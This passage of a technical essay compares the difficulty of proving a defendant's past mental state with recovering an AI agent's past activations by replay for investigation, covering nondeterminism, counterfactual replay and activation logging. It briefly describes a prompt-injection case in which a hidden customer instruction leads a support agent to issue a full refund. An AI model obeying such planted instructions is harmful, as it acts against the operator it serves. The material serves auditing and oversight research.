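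More precise instruments are improving on this. In *Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep*, Ding, Dunn and colleagues (2025) used electrodes implanted in participants' brains to record individual neurons while the participants watched an audiovisual episode once. A model trained on those recordings could predict when each participant later recalled particular people or places from the episode. But the researchers had recordings from the original viewing, and an examiner of a defendant has no such recording from the offense.

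### Why a memory is not a recording

Unlike a security video, a memory can fade or change. Many experiences never become lasting memories, so a person may have been present at an event even if a test finds no memory of it. People also confuse the sources of what they know, and remember experiencing something they only imagined or heard about. Murphy and Rissman point out that questioning someone about an event may itself strengthen or modify the memory, or make the person more confident in it.

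After her arrest, the clinic owner from the earlier example goes over the day of the signing many times with her lawyer, rereads the billing guidance, and sees the disputed claims again as exhibits. A year later, she sincerely remembers thinking that the code was fine. She may have thought so at the time, or the memory may have come from the retelling. A flawless memory detector would find the memory she has now, so it would have the same weakness as Semrau's lie detector test.

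Better scanners may not help. Murphy and Rissman distinguish technological limits, which engineers may overcome, from biological ones, which come from how memory works. If the brain has overwritten its record of the original experience and kept no copy, a better scanner cannot recover it.

Mens rea raises a further difficulty, since a court wants to know what the defendant was thinking, but memory researchers study memories of events. Murphy and Rissman say that nobody has tried to detect a person's memory of their own past mental state, and that it isn't clear how anybody could. A test could still provide indirect evidence. If it established that a defendant had seen bullets in a gun, that would count against his claim that he thought the gun was empty. Similarly, a test might show that the clinic owner recognizes a memo about the correct code, but not whether she first saw it before she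 signed or in her lawyer's office, or whether she had it in mind when she signed.

### Suitcases and guards

In *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017) used fMRI to scan forty people in Virginia as they repeatedly decided whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint. These participants came closer than any defendant has to being scanned during an offense.

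On each trial, participants saw between one and five suitcases, exactly one of which held contraband. A participant who agreed to carry would get one of the suitcases at random. When there was only one suitcase, participants knew they would be carrying contraband, and Vilares and colleagues counted this as knowledge. When there were two or more, participants knew only that there was a risk, which the researchers counted as recklessness. Participants also saw ten tunnels, up to eight of them with a guard, so they could judge how likely a search was. They could gain money by getting contraband through and lose money if a guard caught them. Half of the participants always saw the tunnels first, and the other half saw the suitcases first.

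Vilares and colleagues then trained a classifier on the brain activity from the moment when the suitcases appeared, using only trials in which the participant agreed to carry. It had to tell the knowing trials from the reckless ones. It was correct this often:

| Suitcases in the reckless trials | Risk of contraband | Tunnels shown first | Suitcases shown first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 50% | 55.3% | 32.2% |
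| Three | 33% | 79.6% | 35.3% |
| Four | 25% | 75.7% | 34.2% |
| Five | 20% | 71% | 32.1% |

The classifier worked only for the 20 people who already knew the risk of a search when they saw the suitcases. For the other 20, its accuracy was below chance. Even in the first group, the result for two suitcases was not significantly better than chance. Such a classifier can distinguish certainty from a one-in-five risk but not from a one-in-two risk, so it would be least useful in the cases that lawyers are most likely to argue about.

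The effect of the order counts against the view that the classifier detects knowledge. A smuggler who sees the only suitcase before hearing about the guards still knows what is in it, so the order shouldn't matter if the classifier is tracking that knowledge. Vilares and colleagues suggest that participants may work out the risks only once they have all the information. If so, the classifier may depend partly on the process of making a decision, and either that process or knowledge can occur without the other.

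Two of their checks count against the simplest alternative explanations. Both groups saw the same screen of suitcases, so the number of pictures can't by itself explain the success. The same brain regions also distinguished knowing from reckless trials when there was no risk of a search. *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* (Jones, Montague and Yaffe, 2020), by three members of the team, argues that the brain difference probably exists in both groups and that fMRI can't yet detect it in one of them. That may be right, but a jury can't use a difference that the scanner can't detect.

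It is also unclear whether the participants were ever knowing or reckless in the legal sense. They committed no crime, although Vanderbilt University's announcement, *Neuroscientists can measure criminal intent* (2017), described a measurement of intent made "while a crime is being committed". They faced no risk of jail, and the instructions referred to "valuable content" instead of contraband to avoid putting off people who dislike breaking the law. In *Neuroscience and the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Categories* (2021), Kuersten and Medaglia doubt that the task produced either mental state. They think researchers need reliable ways to induce and measure such states, and then an agreed way of matching them to the Code, before they test the brain.

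Despite these doubts, the experiment is serious. The team included some of the leading American scholars of criminal responsibility, and they were careful about what they had shown. They wrote that it would be "absurd" to reduce the assessment of a defendant's mental state to the classification of brain data, and that they did not know whether anyone could, even in principle, use brain data to classify a mental state from minutes or years before. They suggested that future studies might try to recreate the state by showing people pictures of the circumstances. Such a study would face the difficulty Murphy raised of finding a task that brings back the original intention.

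### The four levels with a perfect scanner

Suppose that all the practical problems disappear. From the day she opens her clinic, the owner wears a weightless device that records every signal from every neuron in her brain, and the police obtain the whole, unaltered recording. The recording would still be more useful for some of the Code's four levels than for others.

**Purpose.** The recording may well contain the moment when she thinks of the money and picks the code. But people often carry out plans without thinking about them. If she decides on Monday to bill everything at the higher rate, and signs the claims on Friday while thinking about something else, she still acts purposely, and the police need both days' recordings. They also have to distinguish wanting the overpayment from merely expecting it, since she might think about the money either way. A natural test is whether she would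 have chosen the same code if it had paid no more than the correct one. The recording only shows what happened in her brain, so applying that test would require a theory of how her brain produces choices.

**Knowledge** is harder to find when it is dispositional, like the correct code that the owner learned on a course last year but isn't thinking about. A device that also mapped the connections between her neurons might capture it in some form. But whether she *knows* that a code is wrong depends partly on whether it is in fact wrong. If she is certain that it is wrong and it is right, she has a false belief, yet her brain could be in exactly the same state as if she had known. The brain recording alone therefore can't establish knowledge, though this isn't much of a problem in court, since the jury can look up the code.

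The Code also sometimes counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge. Jones and colleagues ask whether brain data could distinguish that awareness from certainty, but they have no answer yet.

**Recklessness.** A scan would perhaps be most useful for detecting awareness of a risk. If a colleague's warning crosses the owner's mind as she signs, that thought is an occurrent state at a specific time. But recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustifiable. A surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation to save a dying patient is vividly aware of the risk but isn't reckless. Bigenwald and Chambon (2019), in *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience*, go further and class recklessness with negligence, as something courts judge by comparison with a reasonable person.

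**Negligence.** A recording that shows no awareness of the risk would help rule out recklessness, but it wouldn't establish negligence, because someone who makes an innocent mistake is also unaware of the risk. To tell negligence from an innocent mistake, the jury needs to know about billing practice and what her colleagues told her. It must also decide how much care to expect, which a scan of her brain can't show.

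### Persons, brains and behavior

Some philosophers and lawyers think that the project of finding mental states in brains starts from a confusion. In *Minds, Brains, and Law* (2013), the legal scholars Michael Pardo and Dennis Patterson argue that knowledge and intent belong to people, and that attributing them to a brain makes no sense. On their view, saying that the clinic owner knows the correct code describes what she can do, such as answer a question about it or correct a colleague who gets it wrong. If brain activity turns out to accompany such abilities, it can serve as evidence of them, but it isn't the knowledge itself.

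Stephen Morse, a law professor and psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, reaches a similar position from criminal law. He holds that the law's criteria for responsibility are behavioral, and Bigenwald and Chambon quote his slogan, "Brains are not responsible. Acting people are." On his view, the law can punish teenagers more mildly than adults if they behave differently in ways that matter to responsibility, but the unfinished wiring of their brains is no reason to do so without such a difference in behavior.

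The history of the Code supports Morse. Its principal drafter, Herbert Wechsler, doubted that science had much to contribute to criminal law and preferred to describe mental states in ordinary language. Kuersten and Medaglia note that the drafters' comments on the four levels refer to no psychological research. They conclude that researchers must study what people experience and do to show whether these states exist, so brain research has to wait until that work is finished.

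One reply is that mental states depend on the brain. An older edition of the National Academies' guide for judges says that if physical states of the brain produce our mental states, then a growing ability to discern those physical states "will have huge implications for the law". Jones and colleagues apply this to the Code's categories of "knowing" and "reckless". The suitcase experiment found a brain difference between the two, at least under some conditions. No such difference would be expected if, as some critics suspect, the categories were just labels that juries attach to people they want to punish more or less. Jones and colleagues therefore think the finding weakens the case for merging them.

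That is a reasonable use of the result, but it concerns whether the categories are real, not whether anyone can place a particular defendant in one of them. Two people who differ in what they know may always differ somewhere in their brains, just as two books with different plots always differ somewhere in their ink, but someone who can't read the language couldn't tell which book was the murder mystery.

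Another reply is that behavior is a poor guide too. Gideon Yaffe, a Yale philosopher who worked on the suitcase experiment, told the ABA Journal that behavior doesn't always reveal mental states shaped by mental illness. Ordinary readers also have trouble with the Code's categories. In one set of experiments that Kuersten and Medaglia describe, people read short stories about crimes and chose among the four levels and "blameless". They identified knowing conduct about 50% of the time and reckless conduct about 40%.

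Jones and colleagues say that their classifier beat ordinary people by a wide margin. The comparison overstates the classifier's advantage because the tasks differed. The classifier chose between two options in a game with exact probabilities, where the experimenters had fixed the right answer by the number of suitcases, while the people had to interpret a story. Still, if jurors confuse knowledge with recklessness about as often as these experiments suggest, it would be strange to refuse better evidence merely because it came from a brain scan.

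Pardo and Patterson can accept it, since they allow that brain activity can be evidence of a mental state, as a high thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. An intention that nobody could have detected from the outside is still an intention. A fraudster may keep her plan entirely to herself, and most people would say that she had it all along. Their argument does establish that someone must first connect the brain evidence to the mental state, using some other way of telling what people know and intend. Morse, despite his skepticism, co-wrote the suitcase study and told the ABA Journal that it "made modest but serious progress" toward finding brain activity that distinguishes knowledge from recklessness.

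### Two gaps

The retrospective mental state problem combines two difficulties. The time gap is the interval between the state of mind and the measurement. The reading gap is the step from a physical measurement to a conclusion about what somebody knew or intended. They are easy to confuse because a brain scan done for trial involves both.

A time gap and difficulty interpreting the record can each occur without the other. The school's camera recordings of Chism had no time gap, but the experts still disagreed about how to interpret them. In the suitcase experiment, the measurement came at the moment of decision, but the classifier still failed for half the participants. In the face experiment, by contrast, the classifier could detect with moderate success whether a person felt during the scan that a face was familiar, but it gave very little information about whether the person had seen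 the face an hour before.

A perfect recording from the time of the offense would therefore remove the delay between the offense and the measurement, but inferring a mental state from the recording would be as hard as before. More data might even make that inference harder, because the owner's device would produce far more than anyone could inspect, and nobody would know in advance which signals mattered.

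Researchers usually narrow the reading gap by training a classifier on examples in which they already know the answer. Vilares and colleagues describe their method as "parasitic" on this knowledge. They could label a participant as knowing only because they had shown that person a single suitcase, and common sense told them what someone in that position knows. Researchers can't set up real crimes this way, so to train a classifier on real defendants they would need another source of labels, most obviously confessions or verdicts. A confession may be false, and a verdict is a jury's interpretation of how the defendant behaved. A classifier trained on verdicts would at best learn to predict what juries decide, including their mistakes.

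## Recovering an AI model's past activations by re-running it

An engineer with the right files can repeat a language model's original calculation instead of inferring the model's earlier state from a later measurement.

Suppose that a billing agent, a language model that reads patient files and submits claims through software tools, sends Medicare a claim with the wrong code in March, and an investigator takes up the case in November. Call the model's weights *W*, and number the tokens in the transcript *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, including the tokens that the model wrote itself. The activations at layer *l* and token *i* are then

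*a*(*l*, *i*) = *F*ₗ(*W*; *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ᵢ)

where *F*ₗ stands for all the attention and network steps up to that layer. The formula contains no date. With the same weights and the same tokens, the calculation gives the same activations in November as in March, apart from rounding. Nobody could do this with a person, whose brain keeps changing and who has no complete list of everything they have ever seen or heard.

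The formula also uses no tokens after token *i*. In an ordinary language model, attention at each token draws only on that token and earlier ones, so later text cannot change earlier activations. Although rereading the exhibits might change the clinic owner's memory, adding text to the end of the agent's transcript doesn't affect what the model computes at the token where it chose the code.

The only random step is the software's choice of the next token. The transcript records the chosen tokens, so a re-run can use them instead of repeating the random draws.

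### Feeding in the recorded tokens

A replay of the billing agent's session would go like this:

1. The investigator loads the weights that the agent used in March, and the transcript as the list of token numbers that the model processed. The text alone isn't quite enough, because software may split the same text into different tokens the second time.
2. The model processes the prompt, which includes the operator's instructions, the patient file and a description of the available tools.
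3. The model computes probabilities for its first output token. The software ignores them and supplies the token from the transcript.
4. The model processes that token and computes probabilities for the next one. The software again supplies the recorded token, and so on through the session.
5. Where the transcript shows a tool call, the software inserts the recorded result without calling the tool, so Medicare doesn't receive a second claim.
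6. At the token where the agent wrote the billing code, the software saves the residual stream at every layer.

If many of the recorded tokens turn out to have probabilities near zero, the investigator probably has the wrong weights or an incomplete transcript.

In *AgentReplay*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that forces recorded tokens in this way while the model computes normally, so that they could compare the speed of different serving systems on identical work. Their tests also show that giving the agent the same job again is no substitute for a replay, because runs can differ even when the software always takes the most probable token. They ran an agent under that setting 50 times on each of two programming tasks. On one task, the longest run produced 7.67 times the average number of output tokens, and 31 of the 50 runs got stuck in unproductive loops. An investigator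 who repeated the March job might get a session in which the agent chose the right code.

Replay also lets operators avoid slowing the model down by saving activations while it is working. In the experiments for *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), saving them during generation slowed the models substantially, and the whole job took weeks to months. With replay, an operator needs to save activations only for the few sessions that somebody later asks about.

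### Rounding and other people's requests

In practice, the November activations may differ slightly from the March ones because computers round. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, compared with about seven in the 32-bit format FP32. With so few digits, the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

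Each number in a layer is typically a sum of thousands of products, and a GPU divides up these sums to save time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces most of the variation in models' outputs to how the GPU divides the sums. A server processes requests in batches, and the GPU may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. A matrix multiplication repeated a thousand times on the same data gave identical results, but changing the number of rows in the batch changed the result for the first row. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

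The lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the temperature to zero, so the software always takes the most probable token and all the answers should have been the same. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. The lab then replaced the relevant kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, with batch-invariant versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

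Replay is more reliable than the 80 answers suggest, because the software supplies each token from the transcript instead of letting the model choose it. The answers diverged at token 103, where the two continuations must have had almost equal probabilities, so that a rounding difference could reverse their order. From then on, the answers contained different words, and the model computed every later token from a different text. In a replay, rounding still affects the activations, and attention carries the small errors forward, but they can't change the text.

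Rounding may also have affected what the agent did in March. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) report that for two of 188 requests that called for a model to use a software function, the model produced a different function call when the batch changed. If the billing agent's two possible codes had nearly equal probabilities, the other requests on the server helped determine which one it submitted. A replay would show those probabilities, and it would be odd to say that the agent had a settled purpose.

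### Live states and re-fed states

While a model writes, its software caches each token's keys and values, which attention uses when processing later tokens. An investigator can rebuild this cache quickly by feeding in the whole transcript in one pass, as if it were all a prompt, or slowly by feeding in the model's own output one token at a time, as it was first produced. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but they add numbers in different orders.

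Three studies in 2026 measured the effects of this difference. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared models using a cache with the same models recomputing everything at each step. In FP16, another 16-bit format, the two methods produced different text every time in all three models tested. In FP32, both methods produced the same tokens.

*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) examined points in solutions to math problems where the model's two most probable tokens were close in probability. Continuing twice from the original cache gave exactly the same probability for the next token at 61–94% of these points, depending on the setup. Re-feeding the transcript gave exactly the same probability at only 2.6–5.7%, though at nine points out of ten it changed the probability by less than about 5% of its value. With batch-invariant kernels, everything matched at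 all 395 points tested. Matteson develops a tool for saving a model's live state, but recommends using these kernels, which someone else invented, instead where they are available.

The most detailed comparison is by Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*. A 14-billion-parameter model answered 200 hard science questions by writing three separate lines of reasoning and then merging them. Lorup stopped it just before the merge, kept the live cache, and built a second cache by re-feeding the same tokens in one pass. The model then continued from each:

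| | BF16 | FP32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical relative difference between the caches | 1.2% | 0.0004% |
| Continuations that differed | 166 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Final answers that differed | 49 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Answers that changed between right and wrong | 20 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

The overall score hardly changed in BF16, with 93 correct answers from the live cache and 95 from the re-fed one, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Lorup also found that the slow method, feeding in the same tokens one at a time, reproduced the live cache bit for bit in 12 further tests, even in BF16. Both runs used the same machine and software. On a busy server, changing batches would be a further complication.

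Lorup then swapped the caches. In all 67 cases where the two continuations differed, the model followed the cache it received. Chodavarapu and Xu had tried copying the residual stream from one run to the other, which typically removed less than 1% of the difference. An investigator who only wants to read the residual stream at one token can save just that, but they need the cache to resume the agent from that point as it was.

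These experiments compared caches, probabilities and continuations, but did not test whether re-feeding changes the result of a probe, a simple classifier that tests the activations for some property. An error of about 1% seems unlikely to matter unless the result is borderline, but the error isn't evenly spread. In a typical BF16 case, the most affected number in Lorup's cache was off by about 4.4. A practical check is to replay the session several times, with different batch sizes and by both methods, and see whether the probe's result changes.

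Turning on a batch-invariant mode does not guarantee exact results either. Matteson got perfect agreement using the mode in vLLM, a popular program for running models. Lorup tested it in a newer version of vLLM on a newer GPU, and only seven prompts out of ten gave the same text when run alone as when run alongside a copy of themselves.

### Matching the original machine

Even at the same batch size, a replay may differ from the original run if the GPU model, the software, the format of the weights, or the number of GPUs sharing each calculation has changed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bit-for-bit identical results when all four stayed the same.

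Different types of GPU can give different results for the same calculation. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same seven calculations on three types of Nvidia GPU. None of the seven gave the same bits on all three with standard software at FP32 precision, but all seven did with the team's own kernels, which fix the order of every addition. These kernels cover a model's large matrix multiplications but not attention. If the original type of GPU is no longer available, an engineer may be able to imitate it. *Detent* (2026) mentions a system called Hawkeye that reproduces GPU matrix multiplication on an ordinary processor. Cooper and colleagues say this is about ten times slower.

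Software can matter as much as hardware. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that switching between two libraries that compute attention changed the output text for 39–55% of prompts, depending on the model. Rerunning with the same library changed the text less than 1% of the time.

Quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory, is a more serious problem. If the agent ran on a quantized copy of the model in March and the investigator loads the full-precision original, the weights differ, so the replay shows what a closely related model would have computed.

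Activations are harder to recover from a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. A tiny change in the router's scores can send a token to a different expert, and the activations may then change by much more than a rounding error. Pan and colleagues point out that the same tokens may go to different experts in a re-run, so their tool can also record which experts were used and force the same choices. Rounding errors remain even when the routing is the same.

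Verma lists what anyone attempting an exact replay should record. For a replay that forces the recorded tokens, the main items are:

- the exact weights and tokenizer, including any quantization
- every token the model received or produced, including the operator's instructions, the formatting around each message, and tool results
- the type and number of GPUs, and how the model was divided among them
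- the versions of the serving software, drivers and libraries
- the precision of the activations and the cache
- the batches, the order of requests, and what the cache already contained
- for a mixture-of-experts model, the experts that each token went to

Verma calls a description of the run a manifest. A replay bundle also includes the prompts, the history of batches, caches and routing, the state of the random number generator, and a copy of the software environment. Even with all of this, the replay may not match the original exactly, but engineers can find out why it failed. A replay that forces the original tokens instead of sampling them doesn't need the random number generator's state, and one that uses batch-invariant kernels doesn't need the batch history if the kernels work as intended.

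These kernels used to be slow enough that operators had a good reason not to use them. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the lab's improved version of the kernels. Developers have since reduced the slowdown. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a major open model, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and use with minimal loss of speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for another widely used serving program. Qi and colleagues make only chosen requests reproducible, by fixing the shape of the batches that contain them, and report less than half the delay of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. An operator could use this method for an agent that submits claims and run everything else normally.

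### What replay cannot recover

The replay requires the model's original weights, the numbers that determine its activations. A newer version won't work because training has changed them. A clinic that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have the weights, so only the developer can run the replay.

The transcript may also omit part of the model's input. Cooper and colleagues found an example in Llama 3.2, whose standard formatting inserts the current date into the prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different results on GPUs that otherwise agreed. An investigator who replays the March session in November with the same formatting might unknowingly put the November date in the prompt. If the billing code expired in June, the wrong date could change the activations the investigator wants to read.

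Tool results are easier to lose. Suppose the agent looked up Medicare's fee schedule online, and the operator kept the agent's summary of the page but not the page itself. The website may have changed since, so calling the tool again might not return the same page. The investigator could guess what was on the page, but the replay would then show how the model responds to the guess.

Some newer designs also change part of the model while it is in use. In test-time training, a layer keeps a memory that works like a small set of weights and updates it with each token. *ParaTTT* (2026) describes a version that processes prompts with a fast approximation and generated tokens with an exact calculation. The results of the two methods gradually diverge on texts longer than those in training. In the design described in *Write Back the Δ* (2026), each token passes an update to the next, but one way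 of running it reads the prompt in parallel and passes updates only while the model writes. In either design, an investigator who feeds the agent's own words back in as a prompt may get a different internal state from the one the agent had in March.

Re-running the model can still work if the tokens determine the state, because an engineer can process each token the way the model originally did. It is harder when the memory persists between sessions. The agent's state in March might then depend on everything it had read since January, and the investigator would need either a saved copy of the memory or every earlier transcript in order. The same problem arises when agents exchange vectors instead of text and nobody keeps the vectors. In these cases, the investigator needs a record made at the time.

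### Changing one fact and running it again

An investigator can re-run the billing agent in almost exactly the situation it originally faced, but with a different fee schedule, to test whether it would have chosen the same code for no extra money. A court can't do this with the clinic owner, and even a perfect recording of her brain wouldn't by itself show what she would have chosen.

In counterfactual replay, the investigator replays the March session up to the point before the agent chose the code, then lets the model continue from there. Suppose the agent picks the wrong, higher-paying code in 180 of 200 runs. The investigator then edits the fee schedule in the transcript so that both codes pay the same, and runs the model another 200 times. If the agent still picks the wrong code in about 175 runs, the money probably had little to do with the choice. If the number falls to 20, the money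 probably mattered a great deal. If Sugarman is right that a guilty mental state must cause the act, the comparison is relevant evidence that a recording alone can't provide.

Sampling again affects the results here, because the tokens are fixed only up to the change. Matteson estimated whether close choices helped or hurt the final answer, and found that two identical sets of runs, submitted seconds apart, gave different results for 9–23% of these estimates. Each estimate used between 1 and 16 continuations per option, so an investigator should use many more before relying on a small difference.

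*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies the method to find which step in an agent's work caused a failure. In its example, a customer sends a support agent a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund, and writes a confirmation. The refund step did the damage, but the agent had made the decision one step earlier. Shah's software can resample any step, force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history, or swap in a different model. It can then run the agent forward many times to see how often the failure still occurs.

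Resampling a step also resamples everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can seem important only because the decisive step comes later. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which resampling still makes a measurable difference. The method found the right step in small artificial systems where Shah had planted the cause, but it hasn't yet been tried with real tools that have side effects.

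Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows how hard it can be to interpret such results, even in a system simple enough to work out by hand. A retrieval step returns *r*, which is 0 or 1. A later tool call, *c*, normally copies *r*, but reverses it one time in ten. Two other steps do nothing. The outcome is

*y* = ½*r* + ½*c*

Mahale's alternative to Shah's approach changes one step while keeping the chance events of the original run the same. The steps that do nothing then correctly show no effect. But suppose the tool call happened to reverse the retrieval in the original run, so that *c* = 1 − *r*. The retrieval's two effects then cancel out, and because the outcome is ½ whether *r* is 0 or 1, the retrieval seems to have had no effect either. An investigator who finds no change after editing the fee schedule therefore can't be sure that the agent ignored it.

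Keeping the chance events the same also requires a record of them, so Mahale wants operators to save the random numbers, even though they aren't needed to recover past activations.

The two methods can also answer different questions. They identified different steps in 52 of 60 simulated runs. Shah's rule identified the tool call, the last point at which the outcome could have changed, while Mahale's measure identified the retrieval, whose result the tool call usually copied. Either step could reasonably be called the cause, so an expert witness would have to say which question they had asked.

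A counterfactual replay also shows what the model tends to do rather than what it did in March. If the agent picks the wrong code in 20 of 200 runs, its choice in the March session may have been due to chance. The edit may also have side effects. A fee schedule in which every code pays the same looks strange, and the agent may respond to that rather than to the change in payment. A careful investigator would try several edits, including some that leave the schedule looking ordinary.

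### Asking the agent why it did it

Replay recomputes the model's state from the time it chose the code, whether or not the model can describe that state. Asking the agent why it chose the code would be easier, but the model would produce its answer from new activations in November. In this respect, the answer would resemble Semrau's answers in the scanner.

Questioning may change a human witness's memory, but adding a question at the end of the transcript leaves the model's activations at earlier tokens unchanged. The answer may draw on those activations, because attention can still reach the token where the agent chose the code. But the model can also make up a plausible explanation from the text, as any reader of the transcript could.

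Language models are unreliable at interpreting such transcripts. Shah cites a benchmark on which the best model identified the step responsible for an agent's failure only about 14% of the time. This suggests that an explanation based only on the transcript deserves little trust, although the models were acting as outside judges, so the figure doesn't measure how well a model can report its own internal states. With replay, the investigator can test parts of the agent's explanation. If the explanation is that the fee played no part in the choice, the investigator can change the fee and see whether the choice changes.

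## What to store, what it costs and what the law requires

An operator who wants a record of an agent's activations can store them while the agent works, or store the transcript and weights and recompute the activations later by replay. The main argument against storing the activations is their size.

### The size of a full log

A full log of the residual stream contains one vector per layer for every token, so its size is

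bytes per token = layers × width × bytes per number

where the width is how many numbers each vector contains. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a convenient example because its dimensions are public. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base* lists a trillion parameters, 61 layers and a width of 7,168. At two bytes per number, as in BF16, each token takes

61 × 7,168 × 2 = 874,496 bytes

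or about 0.87 megabytes. K2 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so the token itself fits easily in 4 bytes. The log is therefore about 220,000 times as large as the transcript.

Storing the activations from a single session is manageable. Google's Gemini 4 Neon can take in a million tokens at once, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). A session of that length on a model with K2's dimensions would produce 874 gigabytes of activations and a 4-megabyte transcript. The log would be nearly as big as the model, since K2's weights, which Moonshot distributes at about one byte per parameter, take up roughly a terabyte. If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, keeping the log would cost about $17 a month.

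A large provider could not keep full logs for everyone. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October 2026 that its model APIs were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*), or about 46 trillion a day. Google doesn't publish Gemini's dimensions, but if they matched K2's, a full log would grow by about 40 exabytes (40 million terabytes) every day. At the same price, one day's log would cost about $800 million a month to keep. That day's transcripts would take up 184 terabytes.

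This estimate could be too high or too low. The traffic figure covers only the APIs, and it may count some text more than once, since agents often resend their whole history with each request. Models can also be larger than K2. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 93 layers, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

### Collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model

*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire, a company that develops methods for examining the inside of AI models, collected one layer's activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons at length, for 3 billion tokens of text. They took up about 33 terabytes after compression. If the model's width is the same as the base model's, they would have taken up about 43 terabytes uncompressed, so compression saved less than a quarter. Storing all 61 layers with the same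 compression would have taken about 2,000 terabytes.

Moving the data was also difficult, because the model slows down badly if it has to wait while each vector travels from the GPU to the computer's main memory. Goodfire's software therefore quickly copies the activations to a spare area of GPU memory and puts a short note about them in a queue. A separate process moves them to main memory, and another compresses them and writes them to disk. A machine with eight GPUs handled 14,000 tokens a second this way, and ten such machines could finish the job in six hours. At that speed, one layer's activations amount to about 200 megabytes a second per machine, and all 61 layers would come to more than 12 gigabytes a second.

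The software also has to sort the vectors by request, because a busy server batches unrelated requests together and splits long prompts into chunks. An investigator would need to know that this sorting was reliable, since a mistake could attach another clinic's activations to the billing agent's transcript.

Goodfire recorded activations while the model processed finished text, as in a replay, rather than while it generated text. It therefore didn't need to support CUDA graphs, prerecorded sequences of GPU operations that speed up servers mainly during generation. An operator who wanted to log a working agent live would also have to make logging work with CUDA graphs.

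At Goodfire's speed, one machine could recompute a layer's activations for a million tokens in a little over a minute. A single session of that length would take longer because each token attends to more earlier text.

### What a later investigator could still learn

An operator can also store less than a full log, but investigators who later have better tools or different questions may need data the operator discarded. The sizes below assume K2's dimensions and a million-token session. For the smaller options, they also assume 1,000 selected tokens, 100 active features per token at six bytes each, and ten probe scores at two bytes each.

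| What the operator keeps | Size | What better tools could find later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All layers, every token | 874 GB | Almost anything about the original computation |
| One layer, every token | 14 GB | What that layer represents, and often what later layers do |
| All layers, selected tokens | 0.9 GB | What the model represented at those tokens |
| Features from one layer | 0.6 GB | New patterns among the old features |
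| Probe scores | 20 MB | Little beyond the original ten questions |
| Transcript, with the weights stored once | 4 MB, plus 1 TB for the weights | Almost anything, if the replay is accurate |

If the log stores activations from all layers, an investigator who also has the weights can work out everything else the model computed, including what attention selected, without the risk of rounding errors from a replay. Without the weights, the investigator can still train new probes on the stored vectors but can't change the fee schedule and run the agent again.

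In an ordinary transformer, an investigator who has the weights and one layer's vectors for every token can compute all the later layers, because each layer uses only the vectors that the previous layer passes on. This doesn't work for Kimi K3, where a layer can also read the residual stream from earlier layers.

An operator who stores activations from only one layer risks choosing an uninformative one. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations differ depending on whether a document in its prompt was also in its training data. The most informative layer was 18 of 32 in a Mistral model, 10 of 28 in a Qwen model and 28 of 32 in a Llama model. In a larger Qwen model, layers 6 and 21 worked well but layer 27 did worse than chance. These comparisons used only 50 examples per model, so the exact numbers may not replicate. An operator who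 had stored only layer 27 of the larger Qwen model would have had almost no useful evidence on this question, and would not have known that in advance.

**Selected tokens.** Saving activations from every layer at the token where the agent writes a billing code takes less than a megabyte per claim. But the agent may have chosen the code much earlier, just as Shah's support agent decided on the refund one step before issuing it. An operator could instead save activations whenever a probe raises an alarm, but then an investigator who suspects that the probe missed a session would find no activations from that session in the log.

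**Features.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. These directions, called features, often correspond to concepts that people recognize. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations it had collected. The sum of features only approximates the original vector, and the operator loses the remainder unless they save it too. If the list has no feature for an out-of-date billing code, an investigator can't add one afterwards.

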